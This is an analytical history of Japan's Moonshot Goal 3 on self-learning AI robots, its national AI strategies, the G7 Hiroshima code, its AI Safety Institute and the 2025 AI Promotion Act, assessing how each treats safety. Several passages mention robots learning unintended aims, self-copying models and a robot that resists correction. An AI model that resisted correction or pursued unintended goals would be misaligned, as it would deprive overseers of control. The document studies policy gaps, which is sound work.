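# Japan's Moonshot Program, its national AI strategy and its AI safety institutions

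## How Japan set its AI-robot goals, 2018 to 2020

The Moonshot Research and Development Program, which the Japanese government launched in 2020, funds high-risk research for up to ten years towards goals mostly set for 2050. Goal 3 is to create AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their environment, become more intelligent and act alongside people. Separately, Japan adopted ethical principles for AI and a national AI strategy in 2019, set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024 and passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025. Much of the early evidence about which dangers Goal 3's planners foresaw comes from a few months around the end of 2019.

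The Moonshot program grew out of dissatisfaction with ImPACT, a five-year scheme from 2013 that gave individual managers wide freedom to run risky projects. In *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) judged some of ImPACT's work "neither daring nor original enough" and noted concerns about a lack of foreign researchers. CSTI's executive members first called for Moonshot-type research on 14 June 2018, according to the Cabinet Office's *Past events*, and CSTI adopted the basic approach that December.

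CSTI, a Cabinet Office body chaired by the prime minister, decides the goals, except for one on health that belongs to a separate headquarters. For each goal, a ministry then writes a research concept that defines the fields of work, and instructs a funding agency. For Goal 3, these are the education and science ministry (MEXT) and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). JST appoints an expert as program director to select the projects and manage them as a portfolio. The Cabinet Office's *About Moonshot Research and Development Program* provides for "stage gates", when the portfolio is reviewed and can change. According to a Cabinet Office outline, the program started with 100 billion yen from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2018 and got another 15 billion a year later.

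### From 25 examples to one robot goal

In March 2019 the government created a seven-member visionary council to propose goals. Yoshimitsu Kobayashi of Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings chaired it, and the members included two artists, a science fiction writer and Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony's computer science laboratory. The public also submitted about 1,800 ideas, according to Kitano (2019), *Areas and Visions for Setting Moonshot Goals*.

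The Visionary Council's *Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2019), dated 31 July, set out 25 example goals. The council wanted goals to be inspiring, imaginative and credible, with "credible" covering scientific feasibility and consistency with existing strategies. No criterion concerned risk, although a note made "human centric" the basic concept of all the goals.

Four of the examples went to Working Group 3, one of several expert groups preparing for an international symposium in December:

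- full automation of agriculture, forestry and fisheries by 2040
- full automation of construction work by 2040
- an AI system for scientific discovery at Nobel Prize level by 2050
- satellite constellations and space robotics by 2035

In the Nobel-level system, AI would form hypotheses from existing experimental data and robots would run experiments to test them, according to Global Government Forum's *Japan sets out its goals in $1bn technological research programme* (2019).

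Toshio Fukuda, a roboticist at Meijo University who later became Goal 3's program director, chaired the group. His slides for it, *AIとロボットの共進化によるフロンティアの開拓* (2019), already included the "co-evolution" of AI and robots, the idea that organized the later work. They also listed safety evaluation among the necessary technologies, along with standardization, modular design and maintenance.

The group reported on 18 December 2019, in the Moonshot International Symposium's *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019). It proposed a kind of machine, whereas the four examples had mostly named jobs for machines to take over. The machine could learn autonomously, adapt, "evolve itself in intelligence" and act with human beings, with or without a human command. Co-evolution meant a loop in which the robot's sensors gather information; the AI interprets and stores it, predicts what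 will happen and decides on a movement; the robot moves; and the result goes back into memory for the next round.

Much of the group's case for starting at once was demographic. It expected Japan's working-age population to fall from 75.06 million to 52.75 million by 2050. Its technical argument matters more for safety. The group wrote that AI had advanced remarkably fast, but that the development of AI able to learn and evolve by itself as humans do "will soon stall". It saw joining AI to robots as another way forward, and argued that research had to begin immediately because experiments with moving machines take longer than work on software alone. The group gave no source for its forecast of a stall, which proved wrong as AI software went on advancing rapidly without robot bodies. Planners who expected AI alone to stall also had little reason to ask what would happen if very capable AI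 arrived decades before their robots did.

On 23 January 2020 CSTI chose six goals, including Goal 3, on AI robots. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called them "six ambitious targets" at the meeting, according to the record of the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2020). Jiji Press put the AI robot in its headline, *政府、2050年までにAIロボ開発 「ムーンショット目標」を選定* (2020). Goal 3 had three targets for 2050, each paired with one for 2030.

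| Field | Original target for 2030 | Target for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Life with people | AI robots that behave well with humans under certain conditions and with which over 90% of people feel comfortable | AI robots that people feel comfortable with, that equal or exceed human physical abilities and that grow in harmony with human life |
| Science | An automated AI robot system meant to find scientific principles and solutions for particular problems | An automated AI robot system that aims to discover impactful principles and solutions by thinking and acting in natural science |
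| Difficult environments | AI robots that operate unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances | AI robots that autonomously make judgements and act where it is difficult for humans to act |

The wording varies between official versions. On the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* page, the 2030 science target is only to "support the process of discovery". The wording of the goal itself differs more strikingly. In the Japanese text, in MEXT's *「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習･行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」研究開発構想* (2020), the goal is to create robots that learn and act by themselves and live together with people, through the co-evolution of AI and robots. That title has no direct equivalent of "evolve itself in intelligence", the phrase that sounds most alarming to an English reader. The phrase comes from the English version, though Working Group 3 had also used it and plainly meant robots that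 develop through their own learning.

Goal 1, from the same meeting, addresses the same shortage of workers but keeps human operators, whereas Goal 3 aims to do without them. Goal 1 aims to free people from limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050, mainly through avatars, which are robots or virtual stand-ins that people operate remotely. The Japanese article *ムーンショット型研究開発６目標決定 ヒトと同等の能力持つロボットなど* (2020) describes how several people would together operate many avatars, in combination with robots, to carry out large, complex tasks.

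### What the group took from national AI policy

Japan had two general AI policy documents by the time Working Group 3 met, and the group cited both. The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government completed in March 2019, is based on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Its seven principles cover human-centric use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The drafters addressed them to society at large, above all to lawmakers and officials. Developers were to write and follow their own principles, and the drafters hoped for an international consensus on these in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

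The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019*, dated 11 June 2019, is mostly about catching up. The council saw Japan falling behind the United States and China, and it set objectives for training people, industrial competitiveness, technology for a diverse society and international networks. One target was to give about 250,000 students a year the skills to apply AI in their own fields. The priority areas for using AI were health care, agriculture, disaster resilience, transport and regional cities. The strategy devotes a single page to ethics, which calls for spreading the Social Principles and building a multilateral framework around them.

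The working group cited the strategy, together with an American robotics roadmap, as a basis for its list of the technologies AI robots would require. Several entries match the strategy's appended research table almost word for word. They include "Trusted Quality AI", the strategy's name for AI whose results come with quality assurance and explanations; computing architecture that imitates the brain; and an "AI scientist" that forms hypotheses, plans and runs experiments, and checks the results. The working group did not always keep the strategy's dates. The strategy gave fiscal 2050 for the brain-imitating architecture, while the working group placed it among technologies for around 2030.

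The working group took an introductory passage from the Social Principles, about redesigning society so that it can use AI "effectively and safely", and also called for respect for human dignity and rights. Its report left out the parts of the principles that are more relevant to an autonomous robot. In the security principle, the drafters conceded that AI cannot always respond appropriately to rare events or deliberate attacks, and they asked for research to assess and reduce the risks. In the human-centric principle, they wrote that people "must judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI. A robot that acts without a command is hard to reconcile with that principle, and the working group did not discuss the tension.

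The borrowing went only one way, as AI Strategy 2019 never mentions Moonshot, although CSTI had approved the program six months earlier and the strategy names another government research program, the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program. The council that adopted the strategy knew about Moonshot, because it had set up the program's visionary council ten weeks before, as the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *Establishment of the Visionary Council for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2019) records. Kitano was both a member of the visionary council and vice-chair of the body that drafted the Social Principles. The two tracks therefore shared people and institutions from the start, but the national AI strategy did not include the robot goal or set safety conditions for it.

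### Kinds of safety concern

"Safety" covers several different concerns in these documents, and the headings do not reliably show which one is meant. Physical safety means protecting people from injury by a robot, which should stop safely, tolerate faults and touch people gently. Security, which the working group treated together with physical safety, means keeping intruders from stealing data or taking over the machine. Ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) cover rights, dignity, liability, legal compliance and public acceptance. Advanced-AI safety deals with risks from highly capable AI itself, including loss of human control, aims that diverge from what people intend, and dangerous capabilities. These risks can arise even when every part works and nobody has broken in, so physical safety and security measures are not enough to address them.

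Working Group 3's discussion of danger was mostly about physical safety. Under the heading "Security", it called for careful thought about how a robot can stop safely, without harming anyone, when parts break or malfunction. It wanted "double and triple safety measures" at every level, from the overall service to the robot, its modules, components and materials. This is sound engineering and the most specific discussion of risk in the report. But the group did not raise the separate problem of how to stop a robot that works perfectly but pursues the wrong goal.

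The report lists tamper resistance under "ELSI", though it is a security measure. The group defined it as a state in which a machine's internal structure and stored data are difficult for outsiders to analyze.

The group wanted this because a robot "may become antisocial" through a contaminated learning environment, hacking or a virus. This is the closest the report comes to a worry about learned behavior. Hacking and viruses are ordinary security problems, and so is a contaminated learning environment if an attacker feeds the robot bad data. But if the robot picks up bad habits from the people around it, its own learning has led it away from what its makers intended. That problem belongs at least partly to advanced-AI safety, and tamper resistance would do little to prevent it. In its list of technologies, the group noted that a bad learning environment gives "strange" results and asked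 for a function to counter this, but did not suggest how one might work.

The group also listed "AI with ethics like human" among the technologies for 2050, just after AI that understands human emotions and communicates with compassion. The phrase could generously be read as a research aim in advanced-AI safety, since a robot with sound ethics of its own would presumably not need watching. However, the group did not explain the phrase, set any intermediate step towards it or propose a way to test whether a machine had such ethics. Oddly, the group's milestones put robots that operate unattended in certain circumstances, and robots "that human can trust", in 2040, ten years before AI with human-like ethics.

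The Moonshot International Symposium report covers malfunctions and security breaches fairly carefully, but barely discusses machines that become very capable. Loss of control and dangerous capabilities do not come up, even where they are relevant. The group observed that AI can search possibilities "at a speed that humans cannot keep up with", but presented this only as an advantage for automated science.

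### The February 2020 research concept

MEXT turned the goal into instructions for researchers a few weeks after the CSTI decision. Its *R&D concept of "Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn…"* (2020) draws heavily on the working group's report. It includes the loop between sensing, memory and action, and the analysis of patents, papers and foreign competition. It omits the report's sections on security and ELSI, which covered safe stopping, layered safeguards, tamper resistance, antisocial robots and human-like ethics.

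Human supervision remained a condition of one of the 2030 targets, which called for robots that operate autonomously "under human supervision in specific situations", such as in outer space and at disaster sites. The 2050 target, for robots that make their own decisions, act and grow by themselves, does not include supervision. MEXT seems to have regarded supervision more as a temporary need of immature technology than as a safeguard worth keeping. The condition appeared only in the original 2030 targets, which MEXT's *「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習･行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」研究開発構想案* (2025) later proposed replacing.

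MEXT gave ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) only one sentence, which said that a system for involving researchers from various fields in these issues "will be considered" to help bring results into society smoothly. CSTI's basic approach, revised that same month, committed the program to establishing such a structure. The Moonshot International Symposium had proposed more. Its Working Group 7, which covered cross-sectional issues and took ELSI as its first theme, found that most ELSI activities in Japan were neither well organized nor institutionalized. In the symposium's *Summary of the WG session*, the group proposed building ELSI into the program from the call for proposals to the final evaluation, with training for researchers, a discussion forum for each goal and secure funding.

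Fukuda, by now program director, met part of that request in a supplement for applicants. He asked them to integrate ELSI considerations into their proposals and encouraged ELSI specialists to join. He gave acceptance by society as the reason for both, which is a narrower aim than finding out whether a robot is dangerous. He also asked applicants to address how AI and robots could "self-modify their own knowledge and functions" to suit their environment, but not how to keep such changes within bounds.

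## The Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Institute, 2021 to 2024

While the first Goal 3 teams began building robots, Japan revised its national AI strategy twice, led the G7 countries in agreeing on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and opened an institute to work out how to test AI for safety.

### AI Strategy 2021 and 2022

On 11 June 2021, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council issued *ＡＩ戦略 2021*, a follow-up to the AI Strategy 2019 it had adopted earlier. The council kept its four earlier objectives and added a "Strategic Goal 0", to protect lives and property in pandemics and major disasters. The Covid-19 pandemic had exposed what the council called an unbelievable delay in digitization in government and business. The council put progress on its planned measures at about 90%, but admitted that their effects were not yet easy to feel.

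The council also noticed the rise of large language models. It counted Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT among the big breakthroughs of the previous two years, and remarked that GPT-3's text read as if a human had written it. It treated the new models as a matter of research competition and did not connect them with any particular danger. Japanese institutes were to develop simultaneous interpretation in time for the 2025 World Expo and adapt transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, to industrial tasks.

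AI Strategy 2021 does not name Moonshot in its main text, although some of its research items closely resemble Goal 3. MEXT was to combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning and aim for autonomous robots that people sense have a mind. By fiscal 2030, the economy ministry (METI) was to produce AI systems that grow and evolve together with people, and MEXT was to produce an "AI scientist" for experiments on cells. Goal 3 also included plans for AI that evolves with people, but the council did not link the two.

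AI Strategy 2022 followed in April. According to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022), its main additions were concrete measures for Goal 0 and new targets for using AI in society. The council's draft, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), mentioned Moonshot once, to cite the visionary council's discussion of the planet's sustainability. It did not mention Goal 3 and referred to robots only in passing.

The draft covers safety more fully under the heading "Responsible AI". The council worried that people would not trust AI if they could not see the reasons for its results. A system might have absorbed a racial or gender bias, for example, or an attacker might have fed it bad data during training. Working Group 3 had raised much the same worry about contaminated learning in robots. The council proposed explainable AI, joint work on cybersecurity and AI, ethical design and audits. Explainable AI could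 in principle also help people notice a capable system with unintended aims, but the council wanted it mainly to keep distrust from slowing the spread of AI.

The council also argued that, contrary to the common assumption, AI would usually do better as an assistant than as a replacement for human workers, because many jobs need very broad information or, like surgery, allow no mistakes. Goal 3's planners envisioned a different role for AI, at least for 2050.

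### From ChatGPT to the Hiroshima code

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 30 March 2023 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had drafted an AI white paper that called for a new national strategy. One expert told the team that the technology would probably affect nearly all white-collar work, and another compared it to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The team thought foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, could trigger economic growth. These proposals were not yet government policy. In May the government set up its own panel of outside experts, the AI Strategy Council, to advise on its response.

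Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and in May the group launched the Hiroshima AI Process, named after the city that hosted its summit. The G7's digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September. That autumn, a statement by the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct, both of which they promised to review and update. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the code to 30 October. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, as VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*, while the European Union was completing its binding AI Act.

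On 1 December the digital and technology ministers endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework that includes the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call this a promising signal of international alignment. However, the members aligned mostly on aims. The G7 allowed each jurisdiction to carry out the actions in its own way, so a government could agree without changing any law. This probably made it easier to agree within seven months.

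The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of 11 voluntary actions. Developers should test their systems before and during release, partly through independent external testers, and keep looking for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what each significant new system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Other actions cover risk management policies, marking AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards, and personal data and copyright.

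Under the first action, the G7 listed risks to which developers should pay attention when they test:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including a system's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law
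- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community

Several of these, including self-copying models, belong to advanced-AI safety, which Goal 3's planners had hardly addressed. The G7 also asked developers to share information about dangerous capabilities, "intended or unintended". It did not name the wider problem of a system whose aims differ from what people want, although a thorough test for self-replication might reveal an example.

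The code has no inspector and no penalties. To help keep developers accountable, the G7 promised to work with the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy democracies) and others on monitoring tools. The OECD launched the resulting voluntary reporting scheme in February 2025. Participating organizations publish answers about how they apply the code.

### Whether the code covers a Moonshot robot

The G7 explicitly invited universities and public bodies, as well as companies and civil society, to endorse the code, so a national university with a publicly funded Moonshot grant could do so.

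The kind of system is a bigger obstacle. The G7 addressed organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. The word "including" leaves room for other kinds of AI, such as robots, but the G7 set no threshold of computing power or capability for deciding doubtful cases. A machine with a learned controller for household tasks would hardly have counted in 2023, though a general-purpose robot running on a very large model of its own could count.

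Many robots fall between these two cases because their makers adapt a foundation model from another company. The code then applies most obviously to the company that trained the model. But the G7 wanted the actions to cover design, development, deployment and use, "when and as applicable", and some risks appear only at the later stages. A language model that gives bad advice in a chat window can injure somebody once it controls a robot arm. The G7 listed the control of physical systems as a risk, so a careful robot maker would have reason to follow the code even if another company trained the model.

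The code would apply to a team only if the team adopted it or the funder required it. MEXT or JST could have made the relevant tests a condition of funding without a new law.

### The AI Safety Institute and the business guidelines

The government then needed an organization to work out how to carry out such tests. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a Japanese institute the following month. It opened on 14 February 2024 to examine methods for evaluating AI safety, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). In an overview of its work, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, 2025) describes itself as the third such body, after those of Britain and the United States.

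J-AISI has its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under METI and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part:

- the Cabinet Office and the Cabinet Secretariat, including its national security and cybersecurity staff
- the Digital Agency and the National Police Agency
- the ministries for the economy, communications, education and science, foreign affairs, health, agriculture, transport and defense

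Five research and technology bodies also belong: IPA itself, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics, and RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, while a steering committee under J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, assesses the institute's own projects. Murakami is a former IBM researcher who became a data executive at the insurer Sompo. Many of the staff are on loan from ministries and companies.

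J-AISI had two direct links to Moonshot, through the Cabinet Office and MEXT, which gave officials a way to bring safety evaluation into Goal 3. But JST, which deals with the project teams from day to day and was best placed to use safety evaluation, is not among the five bodies.

J-AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot stop a release or order a company or university to submit a system for testing. It supports the government by studying evaluation methods and preparing standards, acts as an information hub, and works with research institutes and similar bodies abroad.

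J-AISI published its first two guides in September 2024 and called each a first step. The Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety, published on 18 September, gives examples of risks and of items to evaluate, and suggests who should do the evaluation, when and how. The Guide to Red Teaming Methodology followed a week later. In red teaming, testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would, so that developers can fix them. The guide covers how to organize, time and plan such an exercise, and how to use the findings to make improvements.

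Testing from an attacker's point of view is a good way to find out whether someone can trick a robot into revealing private data or ignoring a safety rule. It is less suited to finding out whether a robot that nobody has attacked has learned something its makers did not want. For that, testers would also have to watch how the robot behaves over time in ordinary conditions.

On 19 April 2024 METI and the communications ministry merged their existing guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business. These explain who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life and suggest how companies should govern their use of AI. Like the Hiroshima code, they are not binding. J-AISI helps METI run the study group on the guidelines. It has also compared them with the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, so that companies can check one against the other.

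### Goal 3's first projects

Goal 3 started with four projects. Mitsuru Ishizuka, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo and an adviser to the goal, described their AI in *Moonshot目標3（AIロボット）のAI*, a set of slides dated 27 September 2021. The table follows these slides.

| Project manager | Robots | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shigeki Sugano | AIREC, a smart robot that stays with one person for life | Predicting and learning movements, adding new skills, communicating with emotion, self-repair |
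| Keiji Nagatani | Groups of small construction machines for varied terrain | Assessing the surroundings, planning and adjusting joint work |
| Kanako Harada | A "robot scientist" | Learning laboratory skills, drawing knowledge from papers, planning experiments and judging results |
| Yasuhisa Hirata | "Robot Nimbus", groups of adaptable robots that assist people | Strengthening users' confidence in their own abilities, managing personal data, smooth interaction |

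Ishizuka noted that three of the projects shared the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that a brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and then acts or learns to reduce the error. Sugano's project applied it as deep predictive learning, and Harada's used it to help a robot acquire skills. Such a robot can adapt to a kitchen that nobody has programmed into it, but this also means its makers cannot list in advance everything it will do.

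The case for joining AI to robots had also changed. Working Group 3 had forecast a stall in AI. Ishizuka argued instead that AI had advanced remarkably since the 2010s, that Japan trailed the United States and China, and that it could hardly compete in purely digital AI. Japan should therefore combine AI with robots, where it was strong. This was a more accurate view of the technology, and it gave planners more reason to think about very capable AI because it assumed that others would go on developing it.

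Ishizuka did not take up that question, and the slides contain nothing on safety or ELSI. They list self-organization, including robots that transform and repair themselves, among Fukuda's aims as program director. Ishizuka also wanted "goal achievement first", on the model of the American moon landing, with new kinds of AI as a welcome by-product. A short talk about AI methods is weak evidence of what the teams did about safety in their laboratories. But since robots that alter themselves were an official aim, it would have been natural to mention limits when discussing them in an introduction to the goal's AI.

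Ishizuka suggested that Goal 3 cooperate with Goal 1, because both needed robots that communicate smoothly with people. But the operator of a Goal 1 avatar can notice trouble and take over, while a Goal 3 robot would need another way to deal with it.

In October 2022, Harada's team announced a robot platform intended to make scientific exploration autonomous. People still controlled it at that stage, and the team demonstrated it at a robotics conference in Kyoto by remotely operating the equipment in Tokyo.

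The program grew in the same year. The Cabinet Office (2022) reported 80 billion yen for Moonshot from the fiscal 2021 supplementary budget, of which 68 billion went to the goals under MEXT and JST. Part of the money paid for an extra call for project managers, according to minutes of a CSTI members' meeting on 29 September 2022. A strategy council of officials and six outside experts had reviewed the additional projects for Goals 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 on 9 September. ChatGPT came out more than two months after that review, so this expansion cannot have been a response to it.

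The strategy council normally heard from the funding agencies every year, which might have made it a natural channel for later concerns. The Cabinet Office described the council's job as advising on the mix of projects, the division of money, private investment, practical use and international cooperation, but did not list safety. The Goal 3 targets for 2030 that MEXT proposed to replace in 2025 dated from 2020, before the Hiroshima code and J-AISI existed.

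### ELSI work on a care robot

Sugano's project worked with the universities of Cambridge and Stanford on a dedicated strand of research into ethical, legal and social issues, which aimed to make the lifelong robot acceptable around the world. The team planned to compare what people in different cultures want from such a robot, write principles for its development, apply them to its design and control, and teach users how to live with it.

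By the end of fiscal 2024 the researchers had analysed how the robot might work in care, convenience stores and housework. They had also prepared checklists and an ethics risk assessment that identifies physical, psychological, privacy, environmental and other risks. According to JST's progress summary, the team planned to use the assessment in designing AIREC. This was an advance on the single sentence about ELSI in MEXT's 2020 research concept, because engineers can design around specific risks in particular settings. Its effect on the robot is harder to judge because the design work still lay ahead.

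The legal researchers compared AI rules in Europe, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, and examined what happens to a person's autonomy when a robot takes part in decisions. An old person who relies on a machine for advice about meals, medicine and visitors may formally remain in charge while making fewer and fewer choices alone. The team called this a wavering of autonomy and proposed understanding autonomy through a person's relations with others rather than as a fixed property of the individual. Its next aims were to find ways to protect people's freedom when robots help them decide and to suggest suitable laws or guidelines.

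This comes closer to the question of human control than anything in the original Goal 3 plans. The researchers were thinking of gradual dependence on a helpful robot, which could happen with modest AI. A robot that resists correction or gains abilities its makers did not expect would require different work, such as testing what it can do and developing reliable ways for people to overrule it. The team's philosophers studied whether a machine can be a moral agent and how responsibility relates to autonomy, but JST reported no capability tests from the ELSI strand.

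## The AI Promotion Act and the national plans for AI and robots, 2025 to 2026

The Hiroshima code and Japan's business guidelines were voluntary, and J-AISI had no power to enforce them. In 2025 Japan passed a law that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the country's first comprehensive AI legislation, but it also relies mostly on cooperation.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. The general provisions took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on a national AI plan and a new headquarters took effect on 1 September.

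### Inside the Act

Legislators defined AI-related technology broadly, as technology that artificially performs human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has no separate rules for robots or highly capable models, so the software that runs a Goal 3 robot falls under the same provisions as a chatbot.

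Under the basic principles in Article 3 of the Act, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI at home and make its AI industry more competitive, for the sake of the economy and national security. Policy should cover everything from basic research to everyday use, and Japan should try to lead international cooperation. Another principle addresses the dangers of AI that people develop or use "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods", which could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement. It calls for transparency and other necessary measures. A team that trained a robot carelessly would arguably be using an inappropriate method, but the principle fits less well if a careful team trains a robot for a good purpose and the robot still learns something nobody wanted.

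The Act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, and the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to adopt and coordinates the work of the ministries.

Article 16 is the government's main tool for dealing with harm. Under it, officials collect information about AI research and use, analyze cases in which misuse or bad practice has infringed people's rights, and consider what to do. They can then give research institutes and companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". That phrase is open-ended, but the Act contains no fines or licensing, and no power to order a developer to test or withdraw a system. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) describes the Act as a framework law, without specific regulations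 or penalties.

### What the Act asks of Moonshot teams

The Act does not mention Moonshot, but several articles apply to the people who work on it.

| Article | Who it reaches | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Universities and public research corporations, including JST | Trying to pursue AI research, spread the results, train specialists and cooperate with government measures |
| 7 | Companies that develop or offer products using AI, such as a project's industrial partners | Trying to use AI actively, and a duty to cooperate with government measures |
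| 13 | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Government guidelines based on international norms |
| 16 | Research institutes, companies and others | Guidance and advice after a government study |
| 25 | JST and other public agencies; anyone else if the headquarters finds it particularly necessary | Requests for documents, opinions, explanations and other help |

Companies must cooperate, while universities need only "endeavor" to do so. Still, Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes the obligations on companies as limited. A professor who founded a company to sell a Moonshot robot would take on the company's stronger duty. In the laboratory, the same professor would have some protection from detailed instructions, because Article 6 directs the government to respect the independence of university researchers.

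Article 6 also calls for research bodies to try to work across disciplines, because AI requires knowledge from both the humanities and the natural sciences. This gives some legal support to ELSI research like that in Sugano's project, although the article does not mention risk.

Article 25 may be the most useful provision for Moonshot. The headquarters could ask JST how Goal 3 teams test their robots, whether any of them checks for unexpected abilities, and who can stop an experiment. It would not need to open an investigation or wait for an accident.

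On 19 December 2025, the headquarters adopted the guidelines required by Article 13. They cover research and development as well as use, and the government had planned to base them on the Hiroshima process. Even a university robotics laboratory that had never endorsed the G7 code therefore had a domestic reason to consider the Hiroshima principles, though it could still decline to apply them.

### Arguments over the light approach

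Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for science and technology policy, presented the government's case on 30 July 2025 in slides on Japan's latest science and technology policy. According to the slides, Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI, and many of its people were uneasy about the technology. The government therefore wanted to encourage innovation while dealing with risks. It would apply existing laws to specific harms, add guidelines where guidelines were enough, and keep its approach compatible with international rules. The risks Kiuchi listed included more sophisticated crime and cyberattacks, leaks, disinformation, copyright infringement, and effects on jobs and education.

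The argument is reasonable for most of these harms. Fraud is already a crime, whether or not the fraudster uses AI. A detailed statute about chatbots might have been out of date before officials finished writing the regulations, and guidelines are easier to change.

The argument is weaker for advanced-AI safety. No older law requires a developer to find out whether a model can copy itself or resist correction, so the new guidelines have little to supplement. Cooperation is also least dependable when a test is expensive or might delay a product. Analyzing an infringement afterward does little good if the first serious case causes great damage. By July 2026 the government had promised to keep reviewing its rules, "including the AI Act", because highly capable AI was making the risks more complex and serious.

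MEXT and JST can influence publicly funded research through grant conditions instead of penalties. The Act's light requirements therefore do little to explain any lack of safety testing in Moonshot.

### The first AI Basic Plan

On 23 December 2025, the Cabinet adopted the first plan required by the Act. Its aim, in the English version of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), was to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government admitted that people in Japan did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work, and that investment lagged behind that of even some smaller economies. It hoped to start a cycle in which officials, companies and the public would use AI more, that use would produce data, and developers would use the data to build better AI for Japan's own problems.

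The government called the intended product "Trustworthy AI" and saw it as Japan's competitive edge. In *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), Miho Tanabe compared the idea with the OECD's AI principles and found a strong emphasis on human-centered values, fairness, robustness and safety. Tanabe also noted that the United States and the European Union have different priorities and methods.

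The listed risks include misjudgments, hallucinations, discrimination, crime, excessive dependence, environmental burdens and cyberattacks. The government wanted to address them partly to "dispel public anxiety" and so encourage people to try AI. The list does not include loss of human control or injury by a robot, although the government promised to consider who should be liable when AI causes an accident.

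The AI plan did not name Moonshot, which is surprising because physical AI, meaning AI that acts through machines, was one of its main priorities. The government wanted to develop self-driving vehicles, systems to manage factories and infrastructure, and autonomous robots that work with people, and to create public demand for AI robots. It assigned the research to the Cabinet Office, MEXT and METI, the first two of which are also responsible for Moonshot's Goal 3. The plan also backed automated experiments under the heading "AI for Science" without mentioning Goal 3's robot scientist. The nearest link to Moonshot was a promise to coordinate with the national plan for science, technology and innovation. MEXT was revising Goal 3's targets at around this time, and the AI plan did not instruct it to include safety evaluation in them.

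### The second plan, July 2026

The Cabinet replaced the plan less than seven months later. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, attributed the quick revision to rapid advances in AI and said that the drafters had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they warned of cyberattacks. But on 19 December, four days before the Cabinet adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already asked for a fuller version by the summer, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026. She wanted it to include investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy. Mythos therefore probably explains the urgency about cyberattacks better than it explains the revision as a whole.

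The Cabinet approved the new plan on 14 July, as MLex reported in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Agentic AI, which plans and carries out a task, checks the result and corrects its own course, is a theme throughout the plan. The government also wanted Japan to avoid depending too much on any one country or company.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) made physical AI even more important, as one half of a "winning strategy." The other half was vertical AI, meaning AI specialized for a particular industry or type of work. Vertical AI would first collect the knowledge of experienced workers as data, and robots and other machines would then act on it. Japan was to develop its own foundation models for robots and strengthen the supply of motors, speed reducers, sensors and batteries. The government expected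 public and private investment in physical AI, especially robots, to reach 10.5 trillion yen by fiscal 2040.

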